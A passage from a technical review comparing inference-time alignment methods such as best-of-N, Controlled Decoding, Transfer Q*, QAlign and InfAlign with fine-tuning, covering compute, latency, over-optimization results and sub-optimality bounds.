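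Mudgal and colleagues describe Controlled Decoding as using one scorer call per token, but Rashid and colleagues count ten. The 29 minutes are therefore the time for a version that scores each candidate separately. A scorer with one output per vocabulary token should come much closer to FaRMA's time.

Measured times can replace FLOP in the break-even formula. Compared with DPO, FaRMA took about 1.8 seconds longer per response and ARGS about 18 seconds longer. On the same hardware, each hour of training that steering saves would offset the extra time for roughly 2,000 responses from FaRMA or 200 from ARGS. On a dialogue task, halving the scorer's size reduced FaRMA's time for the test set from 5 minutes to 3, compared with 2 for the unsteered model, but the average reward also fell.

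Nearly all the added time is spent running models rather than adjusting scores. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports an average of 14.05 seconds per prompt for ARGS. The paper's own reward correction, which solves an equation at every token, adds about 0.03 seconds to a 128-token response.

Blockwise selection takes about as much compute as best-of-N for the same number of candidates, but it may need fewer of them. In a test that rewarded long responses, Mudgal and colleagues matched best-of-50 with 6 candidates per block. They also applied blockwise selection to a DPO-trained model. At a KL divergence of about 5 nats, this model needed 8 candidates per block to reach a trade-off similar to the untuned model's with 32. A developer can thus use some compute for training to reduce the compute needed for each steered response.

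### The cost of rollouts

Methods that complete every candidate before choosing a token need far more compute. With 10 candidates per step and a 500-token response, the first step generates 10 completions of about 500 tokens, the next step 10 of about 499, and so on, for a total of about 10 × 500²/2 = 1.25 million tokens, or 2,500 times as many as the response contains. Scoring the completions with a reward model of the same size roughly doubles the compute, even if that model stores its results for the text the candidates share.

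Chakraborty and colleagues use 10 candidates in Transfer Q* and allow responses of up to 2,048 tokens. At that length, full rollouts would require more than 10,000 times as many tokens as ordinary decoding. They describe no way of shortening the rollouts and report no running times. Xu and colleagues compared the speed of several methods, including Transfer Q*, on 128-token outputs, where full rollouts would still require about 640 times as many tokens. They found their method, GenARM, more efficient than the existing ones.

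Stopping each rollout after 32 tokens would reduce the factor for a 500-token response to about 320, but the reward model would then have to score unfinished text, a weakness of ARGS that rollouts were meant to avoid. Choosing among blocks of 32 tokens, while still completing each candidate, would reduce the factor to about 80. Training a prefix scorer moves the rollouts into training, so the developer runs them only once. Developers can also steer only part of the response. The thesis *Steering Generative AI on the Fly* describes SafeThink, which steers only the first one to three steps of a model's reasoning and lowers the success rate of attacks by up to 63%.

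The break-even formula doesn't apply to the direct form of Transfer Q*, because it starts from a model already fine-tuned for the same reward. It saves no training, so its extra compute is worthwhile only if it produces better responses.

### Waiting time and streaming

A user's waiting time depends mainly on how many token steps must happen one after another, rather than on total compute, because a GPU can generate many candidates at once. The next table assumes 500-token responses, scorers as large as the language model, and stored results for text that a model has already read.

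| Method | Compute (ordinary responses) | Token steps before any text appears | Token steps before the response is complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 1 | 1 | 500 |
| Prefix scorer, one call per token | 2 | 1 | 500 |
| Ten separate scorer calls per token | 11 | 1 | 500 |
| Best-of-16 | 32 | 500 | 500 |
| Blockwise best-of-16, blocks of 32 tokens | 32 | 32 | about 500 |
| QAlign, 30 revisions | about 32 | about 8,000 | about 8,000 |
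| Full rollouts, 10 candidates per token | about 5,000 | about 500 | about 125,000 |

At 50 tokens per second, a fine-tuned model finishes a response in 10 seconds and can stream the text as it generates it. Best-of-16 also takes about 10 seconds, plus scoring time, but the user sees nothing until the end. Mudgal and colleagues consider this delay intolerable for long texts such as essays. Their blockwise method could show the first 32 tokens after about 0.6 seconds. QAlign uses about as much compute as best-of-16 but takes nearly three minutes because its revisions run one after another. Full rollouts would take about 42 minutes, even with all ten candidates running in parallel.

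Best-of-N also can't return a response until its longest candidate is finished. If one candidate runs to 1,500 tokens and the others stop at 500, the user waits three times as long as if all of them had stopped at 500, unless the program cuts the long one off.

Generating candidates in parallel also takes memory, because a language model keeps intermediate results for every token it has read. In a model with the architecture of Llama 3 8B, these take up about 0.13 megabytes per token, so 16 candidates of 500 tokens need about 1 gigabyte and 128 candidates need about 8 gigabytes. A separate 8B reward model takes another 16 gigabytes at the usual precision, which is more than the extra candidates need when N is moderate.

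Parallel sampling takes little extra time only when the hardware has spare capacity. A busy server already fills each GPU with requests from many users, so generating sixteen candidates for one user displaces fifteen other responses. The operator must then buy more hardware or let users wait. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) describes the latency and memory use of a larger N as prohibitive. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) criticizes methods that search a tree of possible continuations because they often put the same effort into every level, whether or not the choice there matters.

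*Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025) uses a small model to draft the candidates for soft best-of-N, then corrects the selection so that the output approximates the larger model's tilted distribution. This reduced total waiting time by up to 28% on mathematics and science questions, a modest gain compared with the differences in the table above.

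### Access to the model

Fine-tuning requires access to the model's weights, or a provider willing to run the training for the customer. Inference-time methods require less access, but how much less depends on the method.

| Method | Needed from the steered model at generation time | Other models needed |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, soft best-of-N, rejection sampling | Complete responses | Reward model |
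| QAlign | Continuations of a given text | Reward model |
| Blockwise best-of-K | Continuations of a given text | Prefix scorer |
| Speculative rejection | Control over a running batch of responses | Reward model |
| ARGS, FaRMA, Controlled Decoding by token | Probabilities of the candidate tokens at every step | Reward model or prefix scorer |
| Proxy-tuning, GenARM | Probabilities of all candidate tokens at every step | Small tuned and untuned pair, or autoregressive reward model |
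| Decoding-time realignment | Probabilities from the tuned model and its reference model | None |
| Fine-tuning | Weights | Reference model for DPO; also a reward model and value network for PPO |

Pan and colleagues describe most training-free methods as usable with closed models, but say that methods acting during decoding often need access to the model's internals. These statements are compatible because the first fits prompting and choosing among finished responses, while the second fits most token-level steering.

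Training the scorer may also require access to the model's next-token probabilities. CD-Q needs them, but CD-FUDGE needs only sampled responses. A developer could therefore train a CD-FUDGE scorer for a closed model and use it to choose among blocks, if the service will continue a partly written response. Using blocks through a commercial service is clumsy, because the program must send a new round of requests for each block. A 500-token response in blocks of 32 tokens takes 16 rounds.

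### Changing the goal after deployment

An operator can swap one scorer for another, or combine several and change their weights. Mudgal and colleagues tested a combination after finding that a scorer for helpfulness and harmlessness also made responses longer. Adding a length penalty during decoding kept responses close to the original model's length but lowered the win rate. Changing the balance between the scorer and the penalty required only a new weight, whereas PPO or DPO would have needed a new training run each time.

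The operator still has to choose the weights. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* replaces manual tuning with a calculation that sets the trade-off between reward and a safety cost under a safety constraint. Any inference-time method can then use the combined score.

A scorer can also be reused with a different language model. Mudgal and colleagues trained a CD-Q scorer for one version of PaLM 2, a family of models from Google, and applied it to two other versions without retraining. In both cases, it did about as well as best-of-K, the strongest alternative. Theory does not guarantee this, because the scorer predicts how the original model would finish a text. The models belonged to one family, which probably helped.

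Operators can also respond to problems that appear after release, such as a new kind of attack, by retraining the scorer instead of releasing a new language model, although the scorer may have blind spots too. *Steering Generative AI on the Fly* argues that training produces a fixed policy, which cannot adapt to attacks that were absent from its training data. One of its methods, Immune, steers models that handle both images and text, and it reduced the success rate of attacks by 30–60% across five models.

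### Different goals for different users

The same flexibility lets an operator give each user a different reward. If the operator already has scorers for brevity and formality, for example, each user can choose how to weight them without any further training. With reward models such as *PARM* and *UniARM*, the operator also doesn't need to run a separate model for each goal.

Fine-tuning can also serve users with different preferences. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to do this. A developer can keep a small set of separate parameters for each user, such as an adapter, or train one model to follow preferences that users state in the prompt. The second approach can adapt the model's behaviour to each user without a scorer or retraining, but it depends on users describing what they want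 and on training data from people with varied preferences, which is hard to collect.

Compute is a weak argument against training separate parameters for each user. By the earlier formula, DPO on 500 comparisons from one user takes less total compute than best-of-16 after about 130 responses, even if a reward model for that user already exists. Few people would supply that many comparisons, though. Xie and colleagues point out that individual users often give too little feedback to learn from, and suggest pooling data from people with similar preferences. A personal reward model has the same problem, since it must learn from the same few comparisons. Inference-time alignment therefore has its clearest advantage when a user's wishes can be expressed as a mixture of goals for which scorers already exist.

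Even then, steering adds computation to every response. Xie and colleagues warn that scoring during generation makes these methods hard to scale to services that must answer many users quickly.

### Removing the steering

Because the steering is separate from the weights, an operator can switch it off at once if a scorer is faulty, but anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can also leave it out. Someone who downloads or steals the weights gets the reference model, and a scorer published alongside it takes effect only if that person chooses to use it. Users who can reach the model only through the provider's service cannot bypass the steering in this way, because the provider runs the decoding program.

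Anyone who copies a fine-tuned model's weights also copies the effects of fine-tuning. Further training can undo those effects, but it takes data, compute and some skill, while leaving out an inference-time scorer takes none of these. Leaving out the scorer is harmless if it only favors shorter answers, but if it blocks dangerous instructions, its absence restores whatever the reference model would have written.

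A developer who plans to release a model's weights can first train the model on its own steered responses, as Berdoz and colleagues did with alignment-aware decoding. This moves some of the effect of steering into the weights, but it requires compute both to generate the responses and to train on them.

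## Output quality compared with fine-tuned models

A break-even point is of little use unless both approaches produce equally good responses. Experiments comparing their quality give different results, largely because some fix the distance from the reference model, some fix the compute per response, and some fix neither.

### A gold reward in place of human judges

Because human judgments of every model in a large experiment would be very expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. They then optimized a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters against these smaller reward models, using either best-of-N or PPO, and tracked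 the gold model's score. Since the gold model defines the true reward in this setting, they could measure over-optimization directly.

They fitted one curve to each method, with d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

best-of-N: R(d) = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β·log d)

R is the gain in gold score. The coefficients α and β differ between the methods, and this β is unrelated to the weight on KL divergence in the fine-tuning objective. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error. They chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

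Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. Best-of-N peaks at d = α/(2β), and its gain falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), and its gain falls to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance.

In practice, the risk of losing the whole gain is much greater in training than in best-of-N sampling. If best-of-N peaks at 4 nats, with about 150 responses, its gain disappears at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million responses. In PPO without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root, d, grew in proportion to the steps. A run about 2.7 times as long as the one that reaches the peak would therefore lose its whole gain. Both calculations extrapolate the fitted curves, and the best-of-N experiments stopped at about 10 nats.

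PPO's gold score peaked higher than best-of-N's, but PPO needed far more KL divergence to reach a given gold score, so best-of-N does better when both methods must stay equally close to the starting model. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare methods, because a policy can change in ways that increase the divergence without affecting the score. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

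In their PPO experiments, a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. Its effect resembled stopping the training early. They caution that these results may depend on the training settings.

DPO also over-optimizes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses GPT-4 win rates in place of a gold score and finds that the reinforcement-learning curve fits DPO and its relatives well. A quadratic in d, which Gao and colleagues used for best-of-N, fits about equally well, so these results give little reason to think that DPO degrades along a different curve from best-of-N.

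*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found a pattern similar to Gao and colleagues' in newer models. The study used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. Aouad and colleagues sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts, then either applied best-of-N or reweighted the whole sample by exp(reward/β), which approximates the tilted distribution. For both methods, the highest gold score grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This formula explained 99% of the variation for the smallest proxy, though log M without the square root did almost as well. Each tenfold increase in data therefore adds a gain similar to or slightly smaller than the previous one.

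Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy, so their experiment compares the targets of training and selection without the errors that training adds. In their mathematical model, the number of preference comparisons limits the gain of any policy that relies on them, whether the policy comes from training or selection.

### Comparisons at equal KL divergence

Mudgal and colleagues made the most detailed comparison at equal KL divergence. They tested Controlled Decoding on PaLM 2-XXS, the smallest model in that family, against PPO, DPO and identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO with different regularization. To make the test fairer, they used online versions of DPO and IPO, which draw new pairs of responses from the model during training and label them with the reward model. They trained with each of the three methods several times to cover a range of KL divergences below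 10 nats.

In the first task the reward was response length. Blockwise selection with the CD-Q scorer matched best-of-K and beat all three trained models at equal divergence. Token-by-token steering also beat the trained models. The claim that blockwise selection needs up to ten times fewer samples than best-of-K is based on this task, where it needed 6 candidates and best-of-K needed 50. Length is an unusually easy goal because the reward is exactly what the experimenters want, so over-optimization cannot occur.

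For helpfulness and harmlessness, the larger PaLM 2-L judged how often each method beat the untuned model. Blockwise selection did much better than PPO and IPO, while token-by-token steering did little better than either. On summaries, blockwise selection with CD-Q beat IPO. But blockwise selection did not match best-of-K at the same divergence in either task, so the large saving in samples at equal quality does not extend to these learned preferences.

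Mudgal and colleagues argue that their comparison favours the trained models, which directly optimize the trade-off between reward and KL divergence over whole responses. They also used an upper bound for the KL divergence of blockwise selection, which may make the method look worse than it is. Gao and colleagues' results suggest a bias in the opposite direction, since much of PPO's divergence comes from changes that don't increase reward.

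The scale of the reward may explain part of PPO's poor results. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, replaced each response's reward with its rank among 100 responses from the reference model to the same prompt. PPO trained on these ranks had win rates similar to those of GRPO, a newer reinforcement-learning algorithm that scores responses relative to others for the same prompt. Using ranks also narrowed the gap between PPO and best-of-N at equal KL divergence. Older comparisons that used PPO with raw rewards therefore probably overstate the advantage of decoding over training.

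### Comparisons at equal compute

Another kind of test gives the fine-tuned model as much compute per response as the decoding method, for example by applying best-of-N to it as well.

Mudgal and colleagues compared blockwise selection with best-of-K, using 4, 8 and 16 candidates. When the goal was length, blockwise selection on the untuned model beat best-of-K on the DPO model, and its lead grew with the number of candidates. For helpfulness and harmlessness, they applied both decoding methods to the DPO model with 4 candidates, and the results were about equal.

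Faria and Smith matched compute on a wider range of tasks. They ran QAlign on a version of Tülu 3 8B, an open model, that had been fine-tuned only on written demonstrations. They mainly compared it with the DPO version of the same model, which used an equal amount of compute to generate many responses and take a majority vote. The five benchmarks covered mathematics, factual knowledge, truthfulness and following instructions. On average across the five, QAlign made fewer errors than the DPO model with voting. It also made fewer than best-of-N, plain voting and weighted voting on the model without DPO.

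This is stronger evidence than most because the benchmarks measure whether answers are correct, rather than relying on scores from a reward model or another language model. The comparison also leaves out the compute used for DPO training, about 1.75 × 10^19 FLOP, which is enough to generate about 2.2 million 500-token responses from an 8B model. However, QAlign can take longer with the same compute, since only the DPO model can generate its responses in parallel. The result also concerns users who spend a lot of compute on each question, and it does not show that people would prefer QAlign's answers in ordinary conversation.

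QAlign can also improve a model that has already had preference training. With a reward model trained for mathematics, it raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 35% on GSM8K and 98% on GSM-Symbolic, a variant of GSM8K. These are relative increases over the accuracy of a single response.

Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) report in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* that their method matched the win rate of a fine-tuned model on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, without using a reward score. On two other datasets, they claim substantial improvements over the untuned model, but not parity with fine-tuning. The method draws N responses and uses a preference model to compare every pair. It then computes a mixture of the responses that none of them beats more than half the time, according to the preference model. Such a mixture exists even if the preferences are circular, with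 A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which a single score cannot represent. The number of comparisons grows from 120 for 16 responses to 8,128 for 128.

At the other extreme is the comparison of Transfer Q* with DPO, in which the two methods used vastly different amounts of compute. Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 rate pairs of responses to 300 prompts in each of three setups, all with models of about 7 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which Transfer Q* won or tied:

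| Opponent | UltraFeedback | HH-RLHF | Berkeley Nectar |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO model | 70.67 | 77.34 | 70.00 |
| ARGS on the DPO model | 68.00 | 71.33 | 74.00 |
| ARGS on the model before DPO | 86.67 | 72.00 | 75.34 |
| Controlled Decoding, approximate version | 66.67 | 65.34 | 67.34 |

Transfer Q* runs on the DPO model, so the first row shows that extra computation can improve a DPO model but doesn't show that decoding can replace DPO. The baseline also had only one greedily decoded response per prompt. By the earlier estimate, the rollouts for a 500-token response used enough computation for best-of-2,500 sampling from the DPO model, which would have been a much stronger baseline.

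For the last row, Chakraborty and colleagues used an approximation of Controlled Decoding without a trained scorer, because they had no access to the method's code. This approximation still came closer to Transfer Q* than the DPO model did in all three setups.

### Judges, ties and older models

The comparisons with fine-tuned models use different judges and treat ties differently:

| Comparison | Judge | Is the judge the steering reward? | Equal compute per response? | Ties |
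|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N and PPO on GPT-3 | Gold reward model | No | No | Not applicable |
| Controlled Decoding, length | Token count | Yes, but the count is exact | In one test | Not applicable |
| Controlled Decoding, helpfulness and harmlessness | PaLM 2-L | No | In one test | Count as losses in the stated formula |
| QAlign and DPO | Benchmark answers | No | Yes | Not applicable |
| Transfer Q* and DPO | GPT-4 | No | No | Count as wins |

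Counting ties as wins can make a small difference look large. Transfer Q* lost to the DPO model on 29.33% of the UltraFeedback prompts. Some of the other comparisons could plausibly be ties, because GPT-4 gave each response a score from 1 to 10. If 20% of all comparisons were ties, counting each tie as half a win would give Transfer Q* a win rate of 60.7%. If 41% were ties, the two methods would have won about equally often. With 300 prompts, each percentage has a margin of error of about five points.

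Chakraborty and colleagues also compare average rewards, and report up to 1.45 times the reward of the approximate version of Controlled Decoding for their method. The same reward guides the decoding, so over-optimization could also produce these figures.

Using a separate judge only partly removes this circularity. In the InfAlign experiments, the judge is a larger reward model trained on the same preference datasets as the reward model used for training. Its preference matches the human choice in those datasets 76% to 78% of the time. If the annotators tended to choose longer answers, for example, both models could learn to reward length, and a policy that exploited this would win under either model.

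The size and age of the models also matter. Gao and colleagues found that a 6B policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2B policy, although both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Results on small, weak models may therefore overstate how much steering would help a strong one. The proxy-tuning experiments included a 70B model, but in mathematics the steered version performed much worse than the directly tuned one.

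A single run of DPO or PPO is also a weaker baseline than the process used to train many large models. Faria and Smith describe large-scale efforts as generally alternating between training the policy and training the reward model on new human judgments of that policy's responses. This stops the policy from exploiting text that the reward model has never seen. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues' curve predicts that splitting the same total distance d into k such rounds adds β·d·log k to the gold score. In principle, the scorer used to steer a model could also be retrained on human judgments of the steered responses, but most published comparisons include such retraining for neither method.

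### Distilling best-of-N into the weights

A developer who likes the output of best-of-N but not its running cost can train a model to imitate it. With continuous scores, best-of-N multiplies reference probabilities by N·F(y)^(N−1), where F(y) is a response's rank from 0 to 1, so the distance of a policy π from the best-of-N distribution π_N is

KL(π ‖ π_N) = KL(π ‖ π_ref) − (N−1) · E[log F(y)] − log N.

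Minimizing this distance is the same as maximizing

E[log F(y)] − KL(π ‖ π_ref)/(N−1).

This is the usual fine-tuning objective with log F as the reward and β = 1/(N−1). So any algorithm for that objective, including PPO, can train a model to produce in one sample what best-of-N selects from N samples. Balashankar and colleagues connect this reward to distillation methods such as BOND, variational best-of-N and BoNBoN.

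Distillation requires an estimate of F for each prompt. Balashankar and colleagues sample 100 responses from the reference model and count how many score lower than the response being ranked, with ties counted as half. By their error bound, there is a 95% probability that every estimated rank for a prompt is within 0.14 of the true rank. This is too imprecise to imitate best-of-N well when N is large, because the average rank of a best-of-128 response is 0.992, and 100 samples are barely enough to distinguish the top 1% of responses from the top 0.1%.

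BoNBoN, the method of Gui and colleagues, draws n responses to each prompt, trains the model to imitate the best one, and uses IPO to raise the probability of the best relative to the worst. It does this without estimating ranks. Suppose a developer uses 16 responses to each of 30,000 prompts, an existing reward model of the same size as the language model, and one training pass over the best and worst responses. Generating and scoring the candidates takes as much compute as generating 960,000 responses, and training takes as much as generating another 240,000. Distillation uses less total compute than running best-of-16 for every user once the model has served about 38,700 responses.

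The distilled model can reproduce the mistakes of best-of-N along with its benefits. If the reward model gives a high score to a fluent but made-up answer, training makes the distilled model more likely to write it, and the developer can no longer fix this by replacing the reward model.

Sivapiran and Uddin (2026), in *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, tested BoNBoN and DPO separately on five models for writing code. Further training of models that could already follow instructions, with either method, improved functional performance in only 51% of cases and qualities such as readability and style in 53%. The average relative improvements were 4.9% and 10.6%, respectively.

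Models without earlier instruction training gained more in some cases, including 42% in functional performance for Llama 3 8B, but CodeLlama 7B lost 40%. Even after this training, they generally did worse than models that began with instruction training. Sivapiran and Uddin generated one accepted and one rejected answer for each training example, and mainly compared models before and after training. Their results therefore show how the training method performs in practice, but not how closely it imitates best-of-N.

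### Training a model for its decoder

If a developer plans to use best-of-N anyway, the best model to train may not be the one that writes the best single response. Suppose model A always writes responses of rank 0.8 relative to the reference model, while model B writes responses of rank 1 half the time and 0.2 the other half. The table shows how often each would beat the reference model, with both sides using the same procedure:

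| Procedure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One response | 80% | 60% |
| Best of 4 | 41% | 94% |
| Worst of 4 | 99.8% | 62% |

Model A is better for single responses, but Model B is much better for best-of-4, which almost always finds one of B's good responses. The last row applies to safety, where A's consistency is valuable because an attacker may try a harmful request several times and keep the most harmful answer.

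InfAlign trains a model π for the decoding procedure T that will be applied to it. Let T(π) be the distribution of responses after decoding. Training maximizes the win rate of T(π) against T(π_ref), minus β·KL(π ‖ π_ref), where π_ref is the reference model. The KL penalty applies to the model before decoding.

Balashankar and colleagues prove that ordinary KL-regularized fine-tuning can solve this problem if the reward is suitably transformed. This alone is a weak statement, because the DPO relation can express almost any policy as the optimum for some reward. More useful is their theorem on what the transformed reward R must be. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero, with the probabilities required to sum to 1, gives two conditions on the optimal policy π*:

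π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β),

R(x,y) = the derivative of the win rate after decoding with respect to π(y|x), evaluated at π*.

The reward of a response is thus the rate at which the win rate would rise if the model wrote that response slightly more often. R and the policy depend on each other. For real language models, R is also infeasible to compute directly because it involves a sum over all possible responses.

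For best-of-N with continuous scores, the problem becomes much simpler because only ranks matter. Let u be a response's rank under the reference model, and let G(v) be the probability that the trained model writes a response of rank v or lower. The transformed reward is then

Φ(u) = −N² · ∫ (v·G(v))^(N−1) dv, integrated from u to 1.

At the start of training, the model is the reference model and G(v) = v. Φ(u) is then u minus a constant for N = 1, and (16/7)·u⁷ minus a constant for N = 4. With N = 4, moving a response from rank 0.5 to 0.9 adds 1.08 to its reward, and moving it from 0.9 to 1 adds 1.19. With N = 1, the same moves add 0.4 and 0.1. Training for best-of-4 therefore mainly makes excellent responses more likely and gives little weight to whether a poor response becomes mediocre.

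In practice, Balashankar and colleagues use a simpler function, e^(10u), which performed almost as well for N = 4 in their calculations. For worst-of-N they use −e^(−10u), which mainly penalizes the lowest ranks. They estimate ranks from 100 reference responses, apply the function to those ranks, and train with PPO.

The method was tested on PaLM 2-S, with PaLM 2-M as the judge. Compared with the best of the existing methods, which included BOND, BoNBoN and IPO, its best-of-4 win rate was up to 3% higher for helpfulness and up to 8% higher for summaries. For harmlessness, its worst-of-4 win rate was up to 5% higher. These are the largest differences over a range of KL divergences. Every model used the same decoding procedure, so compute per response was equal. A developer doesn't need to know N exactly, because models trained with e^(5u) or e^(10u) outperformed the existing methods for N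 = 2, 4 and 32.

### Training, decoding or both

Several of the best results come from combining fine-tuning with decoding methods. When Mudgal and colleagues applied blockwise selection to their DPO model, they got the best overall trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, though only by a narrow margin at larger divergences. At a divergence of 5 nats, about half came from DPO and half from decoding.

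Online DPO followed by decoding with 8 candidates per block gives roughly the same quality as decoding with 32 candidates and no training. With a scorer as large as the language model, using 8 candidates instead of 32 saves enough compute per response to generate 48 ordinary responses. Online DPO on 60,000 pairs, including generating and scoring them, takes about as much compute as generating 720,000 ordinary responses. By this estimate, training first uses less compute in total after about 15,000 responses. Developers who expect to generate fewer, or who cannot train the model, do better to decode with 32 candidates.

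## Sub-optimality bounds that assume a correct reward

A sub-optimality bound limits how much reward a decoding method can lose on any prompt if certain assumptions hold, whereas experiments show how well the method did with particular models and prompts. The bounds in this section assume that the reward guiding the method is the true reward, so any loss comes from the KL penalty or from errors in carrying out the method.

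### The theorem for Transfer Q*

The direct form of Transfer Q* steers with the completions of a model that somebody has already fine-tuned for the same reward. Chakraborty and colleagues bound its gap against the most demanding comparator, a policy π* that maximizes expected reward with no KL penalty. Let V(π) be the expected reward of a policy π on the prompt x. Their theorem is

V(π*) − V(π_dec) ≤ β · KL(π* ‖ π_ref) − α · h_α.

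Here π_dec is the steered policy, and β and α are the weights on the KL penalties during fine-tuning and decoding. (The paper writes ρ* and ρ_sft for π* and π_ref.) The term h_α measures how far steering moves the output from the fine-tuned model, π_aligned. It is the KL divergence of the steered next-token distribution from the fine-tuned model's, averaged over text that the steered policy writes and summed over positions. It is never negative, and by the chain rule for KL divergence it equals KL(π_dec ‖ π_aligned) over whole responses.

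The first step of the proof compares the fine-tuned model with π*. If the fine-tuning found the exact optimum, no policy has a higher value of V(π) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref), so

V(π*) − β·KL(π* ‖ π_ref) ≤ V(π_aligned) − β·KL(π_aligned ‖ π_ref) ≤ V(π_aligned).

The fine-tuned model therefore trails π* by at most β·KL(π* ‖ π_ref).

The second step shows that steering cannot lower the fine-tuned model's expected reward. Let Q(s,z) be the expected reward when that model finishes the text s after the next token z. At each position, Transfer Q* uses the next-token distribution that maximizes the average of Q(s,z) minus α times the KL divergence from the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model's own distribution is one of the options, with a divergence of zero, so steering must raise the average of Q by at least α times the divergence it causes. Now let the steered policy write the first token and the fine-tuned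 model the rest, then let it write the first two tokens, and so on. Each change raises the expected reward by at least α times the average divergence at the position that changes hands. Once the steered policy writes everything,

V(π_dec) ≥ V(π_aligned) + α·h_α.

Combining the two steps gives the theorem. The paper's appendix proves it in the same way.

The earlier example shows how loose the bound can be. Token a always leads to a reward of 0.5, while the equally likely token b has a 30% chance of leading to a reward of 1. The best policy always earns 1, with a response that the reference model writes 15% of the time, so at β = 0.1 the first step allows a gap of 0.1·log(1/0.15) ≈ 0.190. The actual gap of the exactly tuned model is 0.011, and steering with α = 0.1 cuts it to less than 0.0001. The theorem still allows a gap of 0.188, because the α·h_α it subtracts is only 0.002.

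The bound understates the improvement from decoding because its proof drops a term. The exact improvement at each position is α times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, but h_α includes only one direction. As α approaches zero, α·h_α approaches zero, while the actual improvement at a position approaches its maximum. The bound is therefore a poor guide for choosing α. In a remark, Chakraborty and colleagues suggest choosing the α that minimizes α·h_α, which is a sign error, because the bound is tightest where α·h_α is largest.

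### The role of the fine-tuned model

The second step works for any starting model. Applied to the reference model, it gives the earlier guarantee for Controlled Decoding, that decoding with exact values never lowers the expected reward. Only the first step connects the method to the best policy, and it requires the fine-tuned model to be exactly optimal. Most of the guarantee therefore comes from fine-tuning, and the theorem doesn't show that decoding can replace it.

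As the first section showed, any policy falls below the maximum of the objective by β times its KL divergence from the tilted distribution. If a fine-tuned model misses the optimum, this shortfall is added to the bound. For example, if the divergence averages 0.1 nats per token, it totals 50 nats over 500 tokens, which adds 5 to the bound at β = 0.1.

### How large the bound is

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no gap can exceed 1, so a bound above 1 is uninformative. Suppose a single response has the highest reward and the reference model writes it with probability e^(−60). Then π* always writes that response, and its KL divergence from the reference model is 60 nats. With β = 0.1, the bound before the h_α term is 6. Such a probability is normal for long text. A 100-token response has roughly this probability if the model gives each token a probability of 0.55.

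Subtracting α·h_α lowers the bound too little to help here. By the second step, α·h_α is at most the reward that steering adds, which cannot exceed 1, so the full bound is still at least 5.

The bound is much smaller when many responses share the highest reward. If these responses together have 1% probability under the reference model, π* can be the reference model restricted to them. Its KL divergence from the reference model is then log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, and the bound is about 0.46. A policy that always writes one particular response from this group gets the same reward but may have a far larger divergence, so the bound depends on which of the equally good policies is used as the comparator.

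| Reference probability of the best responses | Bound before the h_α term | Largest possible gap of the exactly tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| 0.1% | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| 0.01% | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| e^(−60) | 6 | 1.00 |

The last column gives the largest gap under any assignment of rewards between 0 and 1 to the other responses. The gap is largest when these responses all fall short of the best reward by the same amount u. It then equals u·(1−p)/(1 − p + p·exp(u/β)), where p is the reference probability of the best responses, and the table gives the maximum over u. At p = 1%, the maximum occurs when the other responses have a reward of about 0.64. They still have 72% of the probability under the tilted distribution, because a reward difference of 0.36 does not outweigh their much higher reference probability.

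The table also shows that a better proof would not make the bound in the last row informative. With β = 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, tilting can raise the odds of one response against another by a factor of at most e^10, or about 22,000. If the best response has reference probability e^(−60) and all others have reward 0, the exact optimum almost never produces the best response, and its expected reward is close to 0. The bound can be informative only if the best responses together have a reference probability above about 1 in 22,000.

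Chakraborty and colleagues call their guarantee doubly robust because the bound is small if either β is small or the reference model is already close to π*. Lowering β to 0.01 would reduce the bound from 6 to 0.6, but the theorem would then assume that training achieves more, since it requires fine-tuning to have found the exact optimum for this β. If all other responses earn 0, that optimum puts nearly all the probability on a response that the reference model writes about once in 10^26 attempts.

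Choosing a weaker comparator is more useful. The first step doesn't require π* to be the best policy, so the inequality holds for any comparator. Learned rewards rarely tie exactly, but many responses may have rewards close to the maximum. If responses with a reward of at least 0.9 make up 1% of the reference model's probability, the comparator can be the reference model restricted to those responses. The exactly tuned model then has an expected reward of at least 0.9 − 0.46 = 0.44, whatever the probability of the single best response.

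### Distance from the reference model

The theorem's second statement limits how far the steered policy moves from the reference model. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max and responses have at most T tokens,

KL(π_dec ‖ π_ref) ≤ (1/β + T/α) · r_max.

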